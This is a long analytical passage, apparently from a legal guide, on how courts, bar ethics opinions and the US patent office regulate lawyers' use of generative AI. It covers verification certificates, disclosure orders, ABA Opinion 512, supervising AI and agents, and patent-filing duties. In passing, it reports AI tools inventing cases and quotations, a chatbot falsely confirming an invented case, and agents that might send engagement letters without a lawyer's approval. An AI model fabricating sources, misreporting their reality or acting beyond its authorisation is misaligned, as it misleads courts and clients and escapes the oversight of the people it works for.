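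The Fifth Circuit dropped its proposed rule in 2024. In its statement, *Court Decision on Proposed Rule*, the court reminded lawyers and parties that existing rules already require them to check filings for truthfulness and accuracy, and warned that "I used AI" would be no excuse. The statement refers filers to Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 6(b)(1)(B), which concerns bankruptcy appeals. This is probably a mistake for Rule 46(b)(1)(B), which concerns conduct unbecoming a member of the court's bar.

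### Courts are adding rules

Law scholars hoped that the Fifth Circuit's decision would discourage other courts, and for a while there was some sign of this. Law360 reported that Magistrate Judge Gabriel Fuentes withdrew his order about a year after issuing it because he had come to think it unnecessary and slightly burdensome.

Since then, courts have added far more rules than they are known to have withdrawn. In February 2024 there were 23 standing orders from about 2% of the more than 1,600 federal trial and magistrate judges, according to Law360's *Judges And Law Scholars Divided Over AI Standing Orders*. By June 2026 the database behind Ropes & Gray's *Standing Orders, Local Rules, and Decisions on the Use of AI* had 145 entries that required disclosure or verification, 5 that prohibited AI and 357 that urged caution. The database also includes state courts and rulings in individual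 cases, so these numbers are not an exact count of orders in force, but they suggest that binding requirements have multiplied since 2024 and that bans remain very rare.

New AI rules increasingly apply to whole courts. The Eastern District of Texas had required only people without lawyers to verify computer-generated content. In October 2025 it decided to extend the rule to all litigants after a rise in filings with unchecked AI output, as Snell & Wilmer's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* explains. Connecticut's state judges now require filers to independently verify any citations, authorities and evidence that generative AI produced, and Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings* reports that a breach can end the case. Oklahoma's highest criminal court, the Court of Criminal Appeals, and at least two county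 courts in the state also have verification rules. The Court of Criminal Appeals' *Rule 1.17 Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* puts the duty on "a person responsible for the document".

The most important addition is a rule that the Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court in Denver, published on November 20, 2026, the first of its kind from a federal appeals court. From January 1, 2027, lawyers and people without lawyers must certify that a human has verified the authorities and quotations they cite (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). The check must establish that every source exists, that quotations and citations are accurate, and that the decisions support the arguments, according to a report by the Russian legal news agency РАПСИ that draws on Reuters (*Суд США утвердил правила использования ИИ в судебных документах*,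 2026). The last requirement covers real cases cited for something they do not hold, which Baylson's order arguably missed.

The Tenth Circuit's clerk, Chris Wolpert, acknowledged that lawyers already had to check their filings but said the court kept receiving AI-assisted papers from people who had not checked them, according to InternetUA's *У США юристів можуть зобов’язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (2026). The court received only a few comments on its proposal, perhaps because three more years of fabricated citations had weakened the claim that existing rules were enough.

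Besides fines, its penalties include striking the document, treating an argument as waived and dismissing the appeal, and judges may sanction the lawyer, the client or both. A client can therefore lose an argument because the lawyer carelessly did not read a case. Rule 11 protects represented clients from fines in that situation, but judges have long held clients responsible for other mistakes by their lawyers, such as missed deadlines.

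Courts are more divided on disclosure. Judge Vernon Broderick in New York requires parties to disclose generative AI used to prepare any filing, and the Northern District of Texas requires the disclosure on a brief's first page, as Yeary (2026) noted on the Drug and Device Law blog. Judges in Cherokee County, Georgia, began requiring disclosure in October 2026, after news outlets including WSB-TV covered the use of AI to draft motions in a murder case (*Metro Atlanta judges now requiring AI disclaimers*, 2026). The same month, New York's state courts issued a guide under which lawyers need not disclose AI use but must verify every citation and keep a record of the verification, according to The Professions Cloud's *New York Courts' AI Guide for Attorneys* (2026).

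### Do the orders add anything to Rule 11?

Grossman and colleagues think that individual standing orders mostly repeat what Rule 11 already requires. Rule 26(g) sets similar requirements for discovery requests and responses, and professional conduct rules require competence and protect client confidences. Grossman and colleagues doubt that an order could deter anyone who is not deterred by the penalties under these rules.

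They also see drawbacks. Lawyers cannot tell whether an order covers Grammarly or the AI inside a research database. A filer who must describe how a tool helped may reveal legal strategy, which the law normally shields from opponents. Cautious lawyers may avoid AI even where it would save clients money. Because each judge writes a separate order, litigants must find out whether one applies and what it requires, and they risk sanctions if they get it wrong. That burden probably falls hardest on people without lawyers, who may not know that standing orders exist and who stand to gain the most from a cheap drafting tool.

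They recommend warnings on court websites and, where a court wants binding requirements, a local rule for the whole court that the public can comment on first. They would even accept requiring people without lawyers to disclose AI help, by analogy with rules in some places about lawyers who ghostwrite papers for such litigants. This conflicts somewhat with their worry about access to justice, since it would place a duty on those litigants that lawyers would not have.

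The claim that these orders are redundant is strong for ordinary briefs but weaker for motions like those in *Johnson v. Dunn*, which neither Rule 11 nor Rule 26(g) covers. An order like Baylson's, which applies to every motion, would have given Judge Manasco a specific breach to cite. The authors also wrote that a lawyer who cites a nonexistent case breaches the duty of candor regardless of what the AI produced, but that duty usually covers only knowing falsehoods.

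An express certificate should also prompt some lawyers to check their citations, because it adds to the risk of signing without doing so. Under Rule 11, a careless signer makes an implied promise and may never think about it. A lawyer who signs a statement that a human has verified each citation, when nobody has, knowingly makes a false statement.

Defenders of the orders mostly argue that a reminder is useful. Casady (2023), in *Judge Starr's AI Order Draws Praise*, found lawyers who welcomed Starr's order as a reminder because there was no guidance in Texas or nationally. Rule 11 contains no warning that a chatbot may invent a case and then confirm that it is real. Such a warning might have helped someone like Steven Schwartz, who believed that ChatGPT was a search engine. People without lawyers may need it even more, because they have no firm policy or professional training to guide them.

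It is hard to say how often the reminder works. Matthew Reeves had read such warnings before he added the false citations in *Johnson*. Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist* reports that Judge Kai Scott in Pennsylvania has required disclosure and certification since March 2025. Raja Rajan still misused AI a second time in a case before her. But cases like these show only the failures, because a lawyer who reads an order, searches for a citation and deletes it goes unnoticed.

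The overall case counts do not show whether standing orders reduce errors either. Henderson reported that Damien Charlotin, who tracks court cases involving AI errors, found that they declined worldwide in 2026 and credits both greater awareness and better models. Standing orders may have contributed to that awareness, but so did three years of embarrassing news coverage. A fair test would compare error rates in similar courts before and after they adopted a rule, and would account for judges looking harder for errors afterward.

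The case for certification seems better than the case for disclosure. Disclosure helps opponents know where to look for errors, and it can alert a co-signer that somebody used a chatbot. But a judge still has to check the citations of filers who disclose nothing, and filers who honestly disclose AI use may lose some of the judge's trust. As generative AI becomes part of ordinary word processors, the disclosure will appear on nearly every brief and give the reader very little information. A certificate that someone has read the cited cases stays useful whether a person or AI drafted the text. The simplest certification rule would apply to all filings and not mention AI, which would resolve most of the objections about vague definitions.

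Grossman and colleagues wrote when most orders came from individual judges. The recent shift to court-wide rules, some adopted after public comment, addresses part of their complaint, since a lawyer in Denver will have one appellate rule to follow. The shift does not help a lawyer who practises in several courts, and Judge Wang still requires a separate certificate in Denver's trial court.

### Canada, New South Wales and England

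Canadian courts acted soon after American ones. In June 2023, Manitoba's Court of King's Bench directed parties to indicate how they had used AI in materials they filed, and the Supreme Court of Yukon directed them to name the tool and say what they had used it for, according to Grossman and colleagues.

The Federal Court of Canada, which hears immigration and patent disputes among others, issued a notice in December 2023 and revised it in May 2024. The revised notice required a declaration in the first paragraph of any document with AI-generated content. It exempted people who used AI only to suggest changes that a human then considered and made by hand. This exemption answers the question about writing assistants that Baylson's order left open, although a lawyer who accepts many suggested sentences one at a time may end up with much the same text as one who pastes them in together. The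 notice urged filers to verify AI output but required them to declare only that they had used AI.

The Supreme Court of New South Wales set stricter limits on generative AI in evidence than in written argument. Its practice note SC Gen 23, in force from February 2025, barred generative AI from producing the content of affidavits and witness statements, and required the people making them to state that they had not used it for that purpose. Experts needed the court's permission to draft a report with it. Lawyers could use it for written submissions if they verified that each citation existed, was accurate and was relevant, but they could not use another generative AI tool for this check.

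A ban on AI use is easier to justify for evidence than for argument. An opponent can look up a precedent to find out whether it was invented, but can't look up whether a chatbot made a witness's statement sound more certain. The witness may not notice the change either, and may later repeat the stronger version in court.

England's senior judges relied on existing duties and did not create a certificate. In *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), which dealt with two cases in which lawyers had filed false citations, the Divisional Court of the High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources. It warned of penalties ranging from public admonition to contempt proceedings and, in the worst cases, referral to the police. It also said that guidance alone was not enough, and that those who run law firms and barristers' chambers must take practical steps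 to make sure lawyers follow it. Judge Robinson made a similar demand of one firm's manager in *Lexos*, but the English judges addressed the whole profession. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, later set up a working group and in 2026 consulted the public on whether court documents prepared with AI need their own rules.

### Judges' own AI errors

Standing orders bind the people who file papers, and Rule 11 does not apply to judges' rulings. In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings after lawyers pointed out serious errors. Judge Julien Neals in New Jersey withdrew a securities decision that contained invented quotations. Judge Henry Wingate in Mississippi replaced an order temporarily blocking a state law against diversity programmes because the order named the wrong parties and misquoted the law. In letters that Senator Chuck Grassley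 published that October, Neals wrote that an intern had used ChatGPT, and Wingate wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool. Both said the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

Judges' use of AI is probably common. Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) sent a survey to a random sample of 502 federal judges for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, and a majority of the 112 who replied used AI tools in their judicial work at least occasionally. The true share could be much higher or lower because only 22% replied, and judges interested in AI may have been more likely to answer.

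The case for treating judges differently is that both sides read a ruling closely and the loser can appeal, so errors are more likely to come out than in an unopposed filing. But a ruling has legal force from the day a judge issues it, and a losing party without a lawyer may not be able to spot an invented quotation. Appeal judges also have to decide what to do with a ruling that contains invented citations. In the litigation over the Mississippi law, a Fifth Circuit judge asked why the appeals court should leave such an order in place and whether the panel could be confident that the false citations had not swayed the result, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand*. In *Johnson*, Judge Manasco gave the lawyers no credit for being right by luck.

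Judge Wingate told Senator Grassley that a second law clerk now reviews every draft, and that his staff print each cited case and attach it to the final version. The standing orders from Judges Starr and Baylson required less of lawyers.

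## ABA Formal Opinion 512 and state bar opinions on AI

Court rules and standing orders govern court papers and hearings, but lawyers also use AI for work that no judge sees, such as summarising contracts, advising clients and drafting patent applications. Their main guidance for that work comes from ethics opinions. The best known one on AI is Formal Opinion 512, *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools*, which the American Bar Association's ethics committee issued in July 2024, about a year after the *Mata* sanctions.

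### What an ethics opinion is

An ethics opinion is a committee's written view of how the professional conduct rules apply to a situation. The ABA's committee interprets the Model Rules, while state and city committees interpret the versions that bind lawyers where they practise. The Florida Bar's governors ordered an opinion on AI in 2023. *Proposed Advisory Opinion 24-1 Regarding Lawyers' use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* was open for member comment until January 2, 2024, and the final version is dated January 19. In Texas, a bar task force asked for an overview, and the state's ethics committee responded in February 2025 with *Opinion 705*, published by Legal Ethics Texas.

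A state can discipline a lawyer only for breaking a rule, so departing from an opinion is not misconduct in itself. Katten's *ABA Weighs In on Generative AI Use in Legal Practice* notes that ABA opinions are persuasive but not binding, and that state bars and courts may take a different approach. A disciplinary panel can still use an opinion to decide what a competent lawyer would have done, and a lawyer who followed the local opinion has a good argument that they acted reasonably.

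Most committees hold that AI creates no new duties, as the Alabama State Bar did in Formal Opinion 2026-01, *Artificial Intelligence Use*. If they are right, a lawyer who filed invented cases before any opinion existed cannot use the timing as a defence. Mohebbi and Brewer (2026), in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance*, told the trustees of California's State Bar that in April the bar had publicised three discipline cases over AI misuse and fabricated authorities. California had not yet amended its conduct rules to mention AI.

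### Opinion 512 duty by duty

Model Rule 1.1 requires competence, meaning the knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that a matter reasonably needs. Under Opinion 512, lawyers need not become AI experts, but they must reasonably understand what their particular tool can do and where it fails, and they may not leave a tool to advise clients or negotiate claims by itself. The ABA committee thought it conceivable that competent lawyers would eventually have to use AI for some tasks. The Texas committee wrote that its competence rule almost certainly does not require this yet, but told lawyers not to retreat unnecessarily from technology that could save clients time and money.

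Model Rule 1.6 requires lawyers to keep all information relating to a client's case confidential, not just secrets. The ABA committee was most concerned about "self-learning" tools, which add what users type to the data that shapes later answers. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering client information into such a tool. To get it, the lawyer must explain why the tool is useful, what information will go into it and how others might use that information against the client. A standard sentence in the engagement letter is not enough. Lawyers don't need consent for uses that involve no client information, such as brainstorming general arguments.

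The committee may have worried too much about models repeating client information to other users and too little about stored copies of that information. Models are more likely to repeat text that appears many times in their training data, so a contract that a lawyer pastes in once will probably never turn up in a stranger's chat. The stored copy seems a bigger danger, because a hacker, a vendor's employee or a litigant with a court order might get hold of it, and a tool can store copies even if it doesn't learn from them.

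Under Model Rule 1.4, on communication, lawyers need not tell clients about every use of AI. They must tell a client who asks, follow any terms about AI in the client's engagement agreement, and consult the client when AI output will influence a significant decision, for instance when a lawyer uses AI to predict a lawsuit's outcome.

On candor, the ABA committee told lawyers to check AI-drafted analysis and citations before filing, and to find out whether the court requires disclosure of AI use. The Rhode Island Supreme Court went further in interim guidelines issued in June 2026, which are reprinted in the Colorado Supreme Court's *Agenda* (2026) for its committee on conduct rules. The Rhode Island court wrote that the prohibitions on false statements cover unintentional ones too, which is hard to reconcile with a rule that forbids "knowingly" making them. It also told lawyers to review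 their opponents' AI output carefully, and warned that even one incorrect citation may require a lawyer to report opposing counsel. Opponents usually find these errors first, so a reporting duty could bring more cases to disciplinary authorities. It could also tempt lawyers to threaten each other with complaints over minor mistakes.

Model Rule 1.5 prohibits unreasonable fees. A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge only for time worked. In Formal Opinion 512's example, a lawyer who spends 15 minutes entering information into an AI tool to draft a pleading may bill for those minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft. Lawyers generally may not bill clients for learning to use a tool that they will use for many clients.

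### How much checking is enough

Under Opinion 512, how much a lawyer must check AI output depends on the tool and the task. This resembles the cost-benefit test that *Hays v. Sony* applied to court papers. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts need not read them all after testing the tool on a smaller set, comparing each contract with its summary and finding the summaries accurate. The committee also thought that lawyers might need to check less when a tool is designed for legal work and has worked well for them before.

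If a client has one lease and wants to know when she can leave, her lawyer should simply read it. A summary that omits the notice deadline looks as complete as one that includes it, and the lawyer can find the omission only by reading the lease.

A company buying a business with 200 leases is closer to the committee's example. Its lawyer might check 20 summaries and find no mistakes. But a tool that gets 14% of summaries wrong would pass that test about one time in twenty, and it would leave about 25 bad summaries among the other 180. Finding no mistakes in 60 summaries would give similar assurance that the error rate is below about 5%. The committee did not say how large a test should be. Any test works only if the remaining leases resemble the ones tested, so the lawyer should read the most valuable and most unusual leases in full.

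Lawyers have almost no flexibility in checking the cases they cite in a brief. *Park v. Kim* requires them to read the authorities they rely on, no matter how good the AI tool is. This takes little work, because the cases are published and a brief cites a limited number.

Patent claims that an AI tool drafts from an unpublished invention are harder to check because no published text contains the right answer. A claim can read well and still be too narrow to stop a competitor, or so broad that it covers something already known. The lawyer has to compare each claim with the inventor's notes and earlier publications, then ask the inventor whether the draft describes what she made. Even if the tool has done well on other inventions, the lawyer has little reason to skip these checks. The choice of tool matters mainly because of what the vendor does with the text, since making an invention public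 before filing can forfeit the owner's patent rights in many countries. US patent practitioners have a matching duty of confidentiality and must also observe limits on exporting technical information.

Some state bars have preferred a fixed rule. The Florida Bar wrote that a lawyer must always review AI work product, and the Texas committee wrote that a lawyer should always verify a tool's responses. California's first draft, a comment to the competence rule, would have required lawyers to review and verify any output (LawNext, *California Bar Proposes Rule Requiring Lawyers to Verify Every AI Output*, 2026). After public comments, the State Bar of California replaced that draft in June 2026. The new draft requires professional judgment about every aspect of using the technology, including what the lawyer enters, but it requires verification only of legal authorities, whether cited to courts,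 clients or other parties.

The second draft is better. If lawyers had to verify every output, summarising 200 leases with AI would be pointless, because they would have to read them all anyway. Verifying every citation takes much less work and catches the error that has caused the most trouble. But the flexible standard lets the lawyer decide how far to trust the tool, and someone new to it, like Steven Schwartz, can misjudge it badly.

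### AI as a non-lawyer assistant

Model Rule 5.1 requires a firm's managers to make reasonable efforts to ensure that its lawyers follow the conduct rules, and supervisors owe a similar duty for the lawyers they direct. Model Rule 5.3 gives managers and supervisors parallel duties for the non-lawyers who help them, such as paralegals and outside contractors. Under Opinion 512, managers must set clear policies on AI, and supervisors must make sure that lawyers and staff get training. The committee drew on its earlier opinions about outsourcing, in which it told lawyers to check a vendor's security and obtain confidentiality agreements.

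State authorities have also compared the AI itself to an assistant. The Florida Bar acknowledged that its version of Rule 5.3 defines an assistant as "a person", but found many of the rule's standards useful for AI. A few months later, the Florida Supreme Court's *In re Amendments to Rules Regulating the Florida Bar* added generative AI to a comment on help from non-lawyers outside the firm, which also mentions investigators and document-scanning services.

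Comparing AI to a paralegal makes it clear that the lawyer is responsible, since lawyers already know they cannot blame a paralegal for a bad brief. The comparison helps less with how to supervise AI, because the usual methods of supervision work poorly on software.

A supervisor who doubts a citation can ask the paralegal to retrace how she found it. When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether one of its invented cases was real, it generated a false confirmation. Newer tools often link to their sources, but the lawyer still has to open the source to check that the tool described it correctly.

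A paralegal who learns that a court counts deadlines in business days will probably remember it next month, but correcting a chatbot may affect only that conversation. The vendor may also replace the model without the lawyer noticing. For these reasons, the California guidance that Mohebbi and Brewer submitted tells lawyers to reassess their tools periodically.

Bar authorities can't discipline AI tools, but they can't discipline paralegals either. Under Florida's comment, supervisors should take that into account. Unlike an AI tool, though, a paralegal can lose her job over a fabricated case, so she has a reason to be careful and to admit when she is unsure.

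Software is easier to supervise in one way, because a firm can run a tool on a hundred old contracts in an afternoon and count its mistakes, a test it would be unlikely to give a new employee. Such testing can replace some of the questioning and training an employee would need. Florida's comment instead tells lawyers to consider the non-lawyer's "education, experience and reputation," but only experience and reputation have any clear meaning for AI.

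The analogy also creates a legal problem. Under Model Rule 5.3, a lawyer is responsible for an assistant's misconduct if the lawyer ordered or approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the harm and did nothing. A literal reading could excuse a lawyer who set up reasonable safeguards and did not know that the AI had invented a case. The Texas committee avoided this result by holding lawyers responsible for the work they submit, regardless of "who (or what)" drafted it.

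A footnote in California's 2026 guidance offers a neater solution, basing the duty to supervise AI on competence and leaving Rules 5.1 and 5.3 to cover people. The question is then whether the lawyer did their own work properly, as it would be if they had misread a law book. Rule 5.3 still applies when the lawyer must supervise a paralegal who uses AI.

### Consent, disclosure and billing

State authorities mostly agree that lawyers must protect client information and charge honestly. They differ on when lawyers should tell clients about their use of AI or ask for consent. The table compares Opinion 512 with the Florida and Texas opinions and the 2026 guidance in California and Rhode Island.

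| Guidance | Consent to enter client information | Telling the client about AI | Charging for the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABA | Required for self-learning tools | Required if the client asks, or if AI will influence a significant decision | General tools are overhead; the lawyer may pass on the cost of pay-per-use tools |
| Florida | Recommended for outside tools that receive confidential information | Required before charging for the tool, preferably in writing | Actual cost for that client; otherwise overhead |
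| Texas | Required if the lawyer is not reasonably satisfied that the tool protects the information | Lawyers should consider it when using confidential information | Actual pay-per-use cost, if the client accepts |
| California | Required if the tool may pose material risks to confidentiality | Lawyers must consider it | Subscriptions are usually overhead; no markup on other tools without written consent |
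| Rhode Island | No separate AI rule; the ordinary confidentiality rule applies | Required if the client asks, or if the lawyer enters client information | Everyday tools are overhead; the lawyer may pass on the cost of some specialty tools |

The opinions differ on whether a lawyer needs client consent to put confidential information into a paid AI tool whose vendor keeps each prompt for a month but does not train on it. Opinion 512 does not automatically require consent, because the tool is not self-learning, but the lawyer must still assess the risk. The Florida Bar recommends consent because an outside company receives the information. A Texas lawyer who has studied the vendor's security and is reasonably satisfied with it may be able to use the tool without consent. The New York City Bar Association's Formal Opinion 2024-5 requires consent if the system will share the information with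 third parties, so the requirement may depend on whether the vendor counts as a third party.

Texas's approach is more consistent with how lawyers treat other services. Its committee pointed out that the confidentiality rule already lets lawyers use copy services and cloud storage if they are reasonably confident that the provider will protect the information. Florida's approach has the advantage of letting the client, who would suffer from a leak, decide. But a client who signs a consent form for every tool will probably stop reading the forms.

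In Joint Formal Opinion 2024-200, the Pennsylvania and Philadelphia bar associations took one of the strictest positions on disclosure, telling lawyers to explain to clients how they use AI and how it could affect the outcome. California's first 2026 draft would have required lawyers to tell clients when the technology created a significant risk or materially affected matters such as cost. The second draft only makes clear that lawyers must evaluate, throughout the case, whether they need to tell the client. A rule tied to significant decisions, like the ABA's, seems more useful than one that covers every use, because a client can't do much with the fact alone that AI helped with a contract.

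Authorities agree that hourly billing must reflect the hours worked. In the Rhode Island court's example, a lawyer who uses AI to finish a two-hour task in one hour bills for one hour. The Texas committee quoted a District of Columbia opinion requiring lawyers to give clients the benefit of such savings.

Flat fees are more contentious. The ABA committee wrote that charging the same flat fee may be unreasonable once AI has made the work much faster. California's guidance suggests that lawyers build the time savings into competitive flat rates, and the Rhode Island court wants a fixed fee to reflect the value of the work. A client who agreed to pay $2,000 for a well-drafted will may not care how long it took, but the ABA's view protects clients who don't know how much AI has reduced the work.

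Flat fees also share the savings from AI more predictably than hourly billing, but they make it more tempting to skip checking the citations. A lawyer who bills by the hour is paid for the time spent reading every cited case, while one on a flat fee earns nothing extra for it.

### AI agents

In 2026 several authorities addressed AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps toward a goal with little or no human prompting. The Oregon State Bar's *Chatbots and AI Agent Communications* (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who tells an agent to sign up a new client, and the agent might gather the person's information, draft an engagement letter and send it without asking the lawyer. The person could then reasonably believe that the lawyer represents them, and the lawyer would unknowingly owe them duties. The Oregon bar considers it prudent to require a lawyer's approval before a chatbot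 acts on its own. National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026) notes that Alabama's opinion also covers agents.

California's guidance is more forceful. Lawyers need to supervise a system more closely as it becomes more autonomous, and they must not let an agent file documents or communicate with a court on its own. An agent may have continuing access to a firm's email and client files, so one badly configured system could expose many clients' information at once. In Rhode Island, a firm that has barred one of its lawyers from a case because of a conflict of interest must make sure the lawyer cannot get information about the case through the firm's AI. A Colorado Bar Association task force has warned about lawyers building their own agents that no one at the firm has vetted.

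Requiring approval before an agent acts is sensible for letters and filings, which are hard to take back. Requiring it for every internal step would remove most of the benefit of using an agent. The harder cases lie in between, such as an agent that reads 5,000 documents and decides which ones a lawyer will see. The lawyer can check the documents the agent selected, but will miss any it wrongly left out unless someone also samples the unselected documents.

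### From opinions to rules

Some states have started to address AI in the conduct rules themselves, usually in the comments, which explain a rule without changing its text. The Florida Supreme Court amended four comments, effective October 2024, to tell lawyers to understand the risks and benefits of generative AI and managers to consider safeguards for it. Rhode Island's June 2026 order added a reference to existing and developing technology to a comment on competence, but the detailed AI guidelines issued with it do not have the force of law.

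California's proposals are the most extensive, with changes to the comments on six rules. The state's Supreme Court prompted them with an August 2025 letter that also directed the State Bar to consider AI agents. The second public comment period closed on August 6, 2026, and the Supreme Court would have to adopt any change. Under California's rules, comments are guidance and not a basis for discipline, so it is unclear how much the proposed comment on candor could achieve. A prosecutor might still have to prove that the lawyer knew a citation was false.

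Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI*, a commentary linked to the legal services company Steno, criticised the first draft for never mentioning agents. The omission matters less than the title implies, because the draft covered "technology", which is broad enough to include agents, and the State Bar dealt with agents at length in separate guidance. But the clearest instruction on agents, the ban on autonomous filing, is in that guidance, which carries less weight than a comment adopted by the Supreme Court.

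### Confidentiality and thorough checking

The duties of confidentiality and competence can conflict. An AI tool usually gives better answers when it has the full documents, and a lawyer can often catch more errors by giving the same documents to a second tool. But each upload gives someone else another copy of the client's information. Even the test in Opinion 512 requires the lawyer to put real contracts into a tool before knowing whether it works. A lawyer can test the tool on published contracts instead, but those may not resemble the client's.

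Removing names works for some tasks, such as asking about the notice period in a lease, and a lawyer can research a legal question without describing the client. But anonymising can also remove a fact that matters, such as the tenant's relationship to the landlord. California's 2023 guidance told lawyers to anonymise client information and keep it out of tools that lacked adequate protection. The 2026 version dropped the general instruction to anonymise and allows lawyers to use riskier tools with the client's informed consent.

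Removing confidential details from a prompt does not work for an unpublished invention, because the technical description is itself the secret. A patent lawyer has to disclose the new feature to the AI vendor to get claims that describe it.

Lawyers can avoid most of the conflict by doing the checking themselves, since reading a case or comparing a draft claim with the inventor's notes reveals nothing to anyone. The conflict remains when a lawyer cannot realistically read everything and needs software to help. In that case, the safest choice is a tool that keeps all data inside the firm. The Florida Bar requires no consent for a tool that discloses nothing to a third party. Large firms can afford such tools more easily than solo practitioners, who are more likely to depend on cheap public chatbots. For a solo patent lawyer with a confidential invention, the practical options are to negotiate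 better terms with a vendor, obtain the client's informed consent, or draft the claims without AI.

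## The US patent office's guidance on AI-assisted filings

Patent lawyers who use AI to draft filings answer to the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) as well as to a state bar. The office decides who may represent patent applicants, and it can suspend or exclude registered attorneys and agents. It also depends on their honesty, partly because examiners have limited time for each application and no laboratory, so they must take many facts from the applicant. A USPTO *Final Order* about forged signatures gave this reason, quoting the 1970 court decision *Norton v. Curtiss*. If an AI tool invents an experiment and the applicant leaves it in, the examiner has no practical way to find out.

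### The 2024 memorandum and guidance

Katherine Vidal, then the office's director, first addressed the problem in a memorandum of February 6, 2024, *The Applicability of Existing Regulations as to Party and Practitioner Misconduct* (Vidal, 2024). Chief Justice John Roberts had recently warned about court filings that cite nonexistent cases. Vidal sent the memorandum to the office's lawyers and to its two boards, which hear appeals and disputes over patents and trademarks. She told the boards that their existing rules were sufficient because they apply no matter how someone produces a filing. She added that simply assuming an AI tool is accurate is not a reasonable inquiry.

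Vidal also wrote that a reasonable inquiry can include finding out how a paper was prepared and whether the method could have introduced errors or omissions. This matters to US agents who file drafts sent by a client or a foreign law firm. An agent who has read such a draft carefully might still need to ask whether AI wrote it, because the answer affects which parts to check most closely.

The USPTO's *Guidance on Use of Artificial Intelligence-Based Tools* (2024), published on April 11, covers patents, trademarks, board proceedings and the office's computer systems. It is longer than the memorandum, applies to everyone who files, and prevails if the two conflict. The office does not ban any drafting tool, and filers have no general duty to report using one. The office also states that the guidance lacks the force of law, so any penalty must be based on the regulations the guidance explains.

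### What still applies in late 2026

The April guidance begins with President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A new order then required agencies to review the earlier administration's AI policies. Jones Day's *USPTO Revises Guidance on AI-Assisted Inventorship* (2025) explains that the office implemented this order in November 2025 by replacing a different document, its February 2024 guidance on who counts as the inventor when AI helps.

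In April 2026, the office's web page *Artificial intelligence resources* still listed both the memorandum and the April guidance on filings as current, but the office had moved the old inventorship guidance to an archive.

The duties come from regulations that the office adopted before generative AI, so revoking the executive order, which supplied the policy background, did not affect them. The office is also enforcing them. In August 2026 it publicly reprimanded a patent attorney over AI-invented citations, according to *USPTO Issues Its First AI-Predicated Discipline Order Involving Hallucinated Cites* (Nikolaidis, 2026). The April guidance's passages on AI-drafted claims need caution because they rely on inventorship guidance that the office has since withdrawn.

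### Signing and checking under 37 CFR 11.18

A person must sign nearly every paper filed with the office, and must insert the signature personally. Most people type their name between two slashes, which the office calls an S-signature. An assistant may not type it for a lawyer, even if the lawyer asks.

Under 37 CFR 11.18, as under Rule 11, a person who presents a paper certifies it. Under the patent rule, the person also certifies that everything they state from their own knowledge is true, that they believe the rest, and that they know deliberate falsehoods can be a crime.

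The USPTO reasons that nobody can certify a paper without reviewing and verifying it. Reviewing and verifying an AI-drafted reply to an examiner includes checking the citations and correcting any errors.

The patent office wrote in one sentence of its guidance that a paper with erroneous facts, arguments or authorities would not comply with 37 CFR 11.18(b), which seems to go further than the regulation itself. Read literally, that sentence, like Florida's new court rule, would put even a careful signer in violation. But 37 CFR 11.18 requires only honest belief after a reasonable inquiry, and the regulation should prevail because the guidance is not law.

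The certification also binds people without lawyers. An inventor who writes her own application with a chatbot certifies the same things as a patent attorney, and the office can penalise her by striking the paper, giving it less weight or ending the application. Unlike an attorney, she has no registration for the office to take away. When the office chooses a penalty, it considers whether the person acted deliberately, has legal training or has done the same thing before, so a first-time inventor's careless mistake should bring a lighter penalty than a professional's.

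### Volunteering information under 37 CFR 1.56

Under 37 CFR 1.56, inventors, the attorneys and agents who prepare or pursue the application, and others substantively involved in it must also disclose to the office all information they know to be material to patentability. This includes facts that could lose them the patent.

Information is material if it adds to what the office already has and either shows, alone or with other information, that a claim appears unpatentable, or contradicts a position the applicant takes in arguing for the patent. The usual example is an earlier article that describes the same invention. Another is a sale of the product years before the application.

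The duty covers only what these people know, so they don't have to search for earlier publications. They can't delegate the duty to an AI tool, and they must correct mistakes they discover later. The USPTO cites the case of Tendler, a practitioner it suspended for four years for not correcting a declaration after learning that it contained inaccuracies.

The office treats AI use like any other fact about an application, so the applicant must disclose it if it is itself material to patentability. A lawyer who uses AI to shorten sentences need not mention it. In a presentation, the office told practitioners that they need not disclose specific AI tools unless the office asks (USPTO, 2024).

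### Inequitable conduct

If the office discovers fraud, or a deliberate breach of the duty to disclose, it must refuse the patent. But the misconduct may not be discovered until years later, when the patent's owner sues a competitor and the competitor's lawyers go through the file. They can then argue inequitable conduct, a defence based on deceiving the office. If they succeed, the court will not enforce any part of the patent, including claims unrelated to the deception.

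The Federal Circuit, the appeals court for patent cases, made this defence much harder to prove in *Therasense v. Becton, Dickinson* (2011). A competitor must generally show that the office would not have allowed a claim if it had known the truth (but-for materiality), and must separately prove that someone specifically intended to deceive the office. The court excepted "affirmative egregious misconduct", such as filing a sworn statement that the person knows is false, from the materiality requirement.

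The duty to disclose is broader than the inequitable conduct defence. *Not Every AI Output Belongs in an IDS* (Akopyan, 2026) reports that the office proposed adopting the *Therasense* test of materiality for 37 CFR 1.56 in 2011 and again in 2016, but finalised neither proposal. A practitioner can therefore breach the office's rule by withholding an article that would not have changed the examiner's decision, without making the patent unenforceable.

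Most AI errors will not amount to inequitable conduct, because the person who missed them did not intend to deceive, but the risk begins when someone notices an error and does not disclose it.

### An application with an invented test result

Suppose a chemist invents a coating that protects steel from salt water. Her patent agent gives an AI tool her notes and asks for a full application. The draft contains an example in which coated panels survived 1,000 hours of salt spray without rusting, but the chemist stopped her test after 300 hours.

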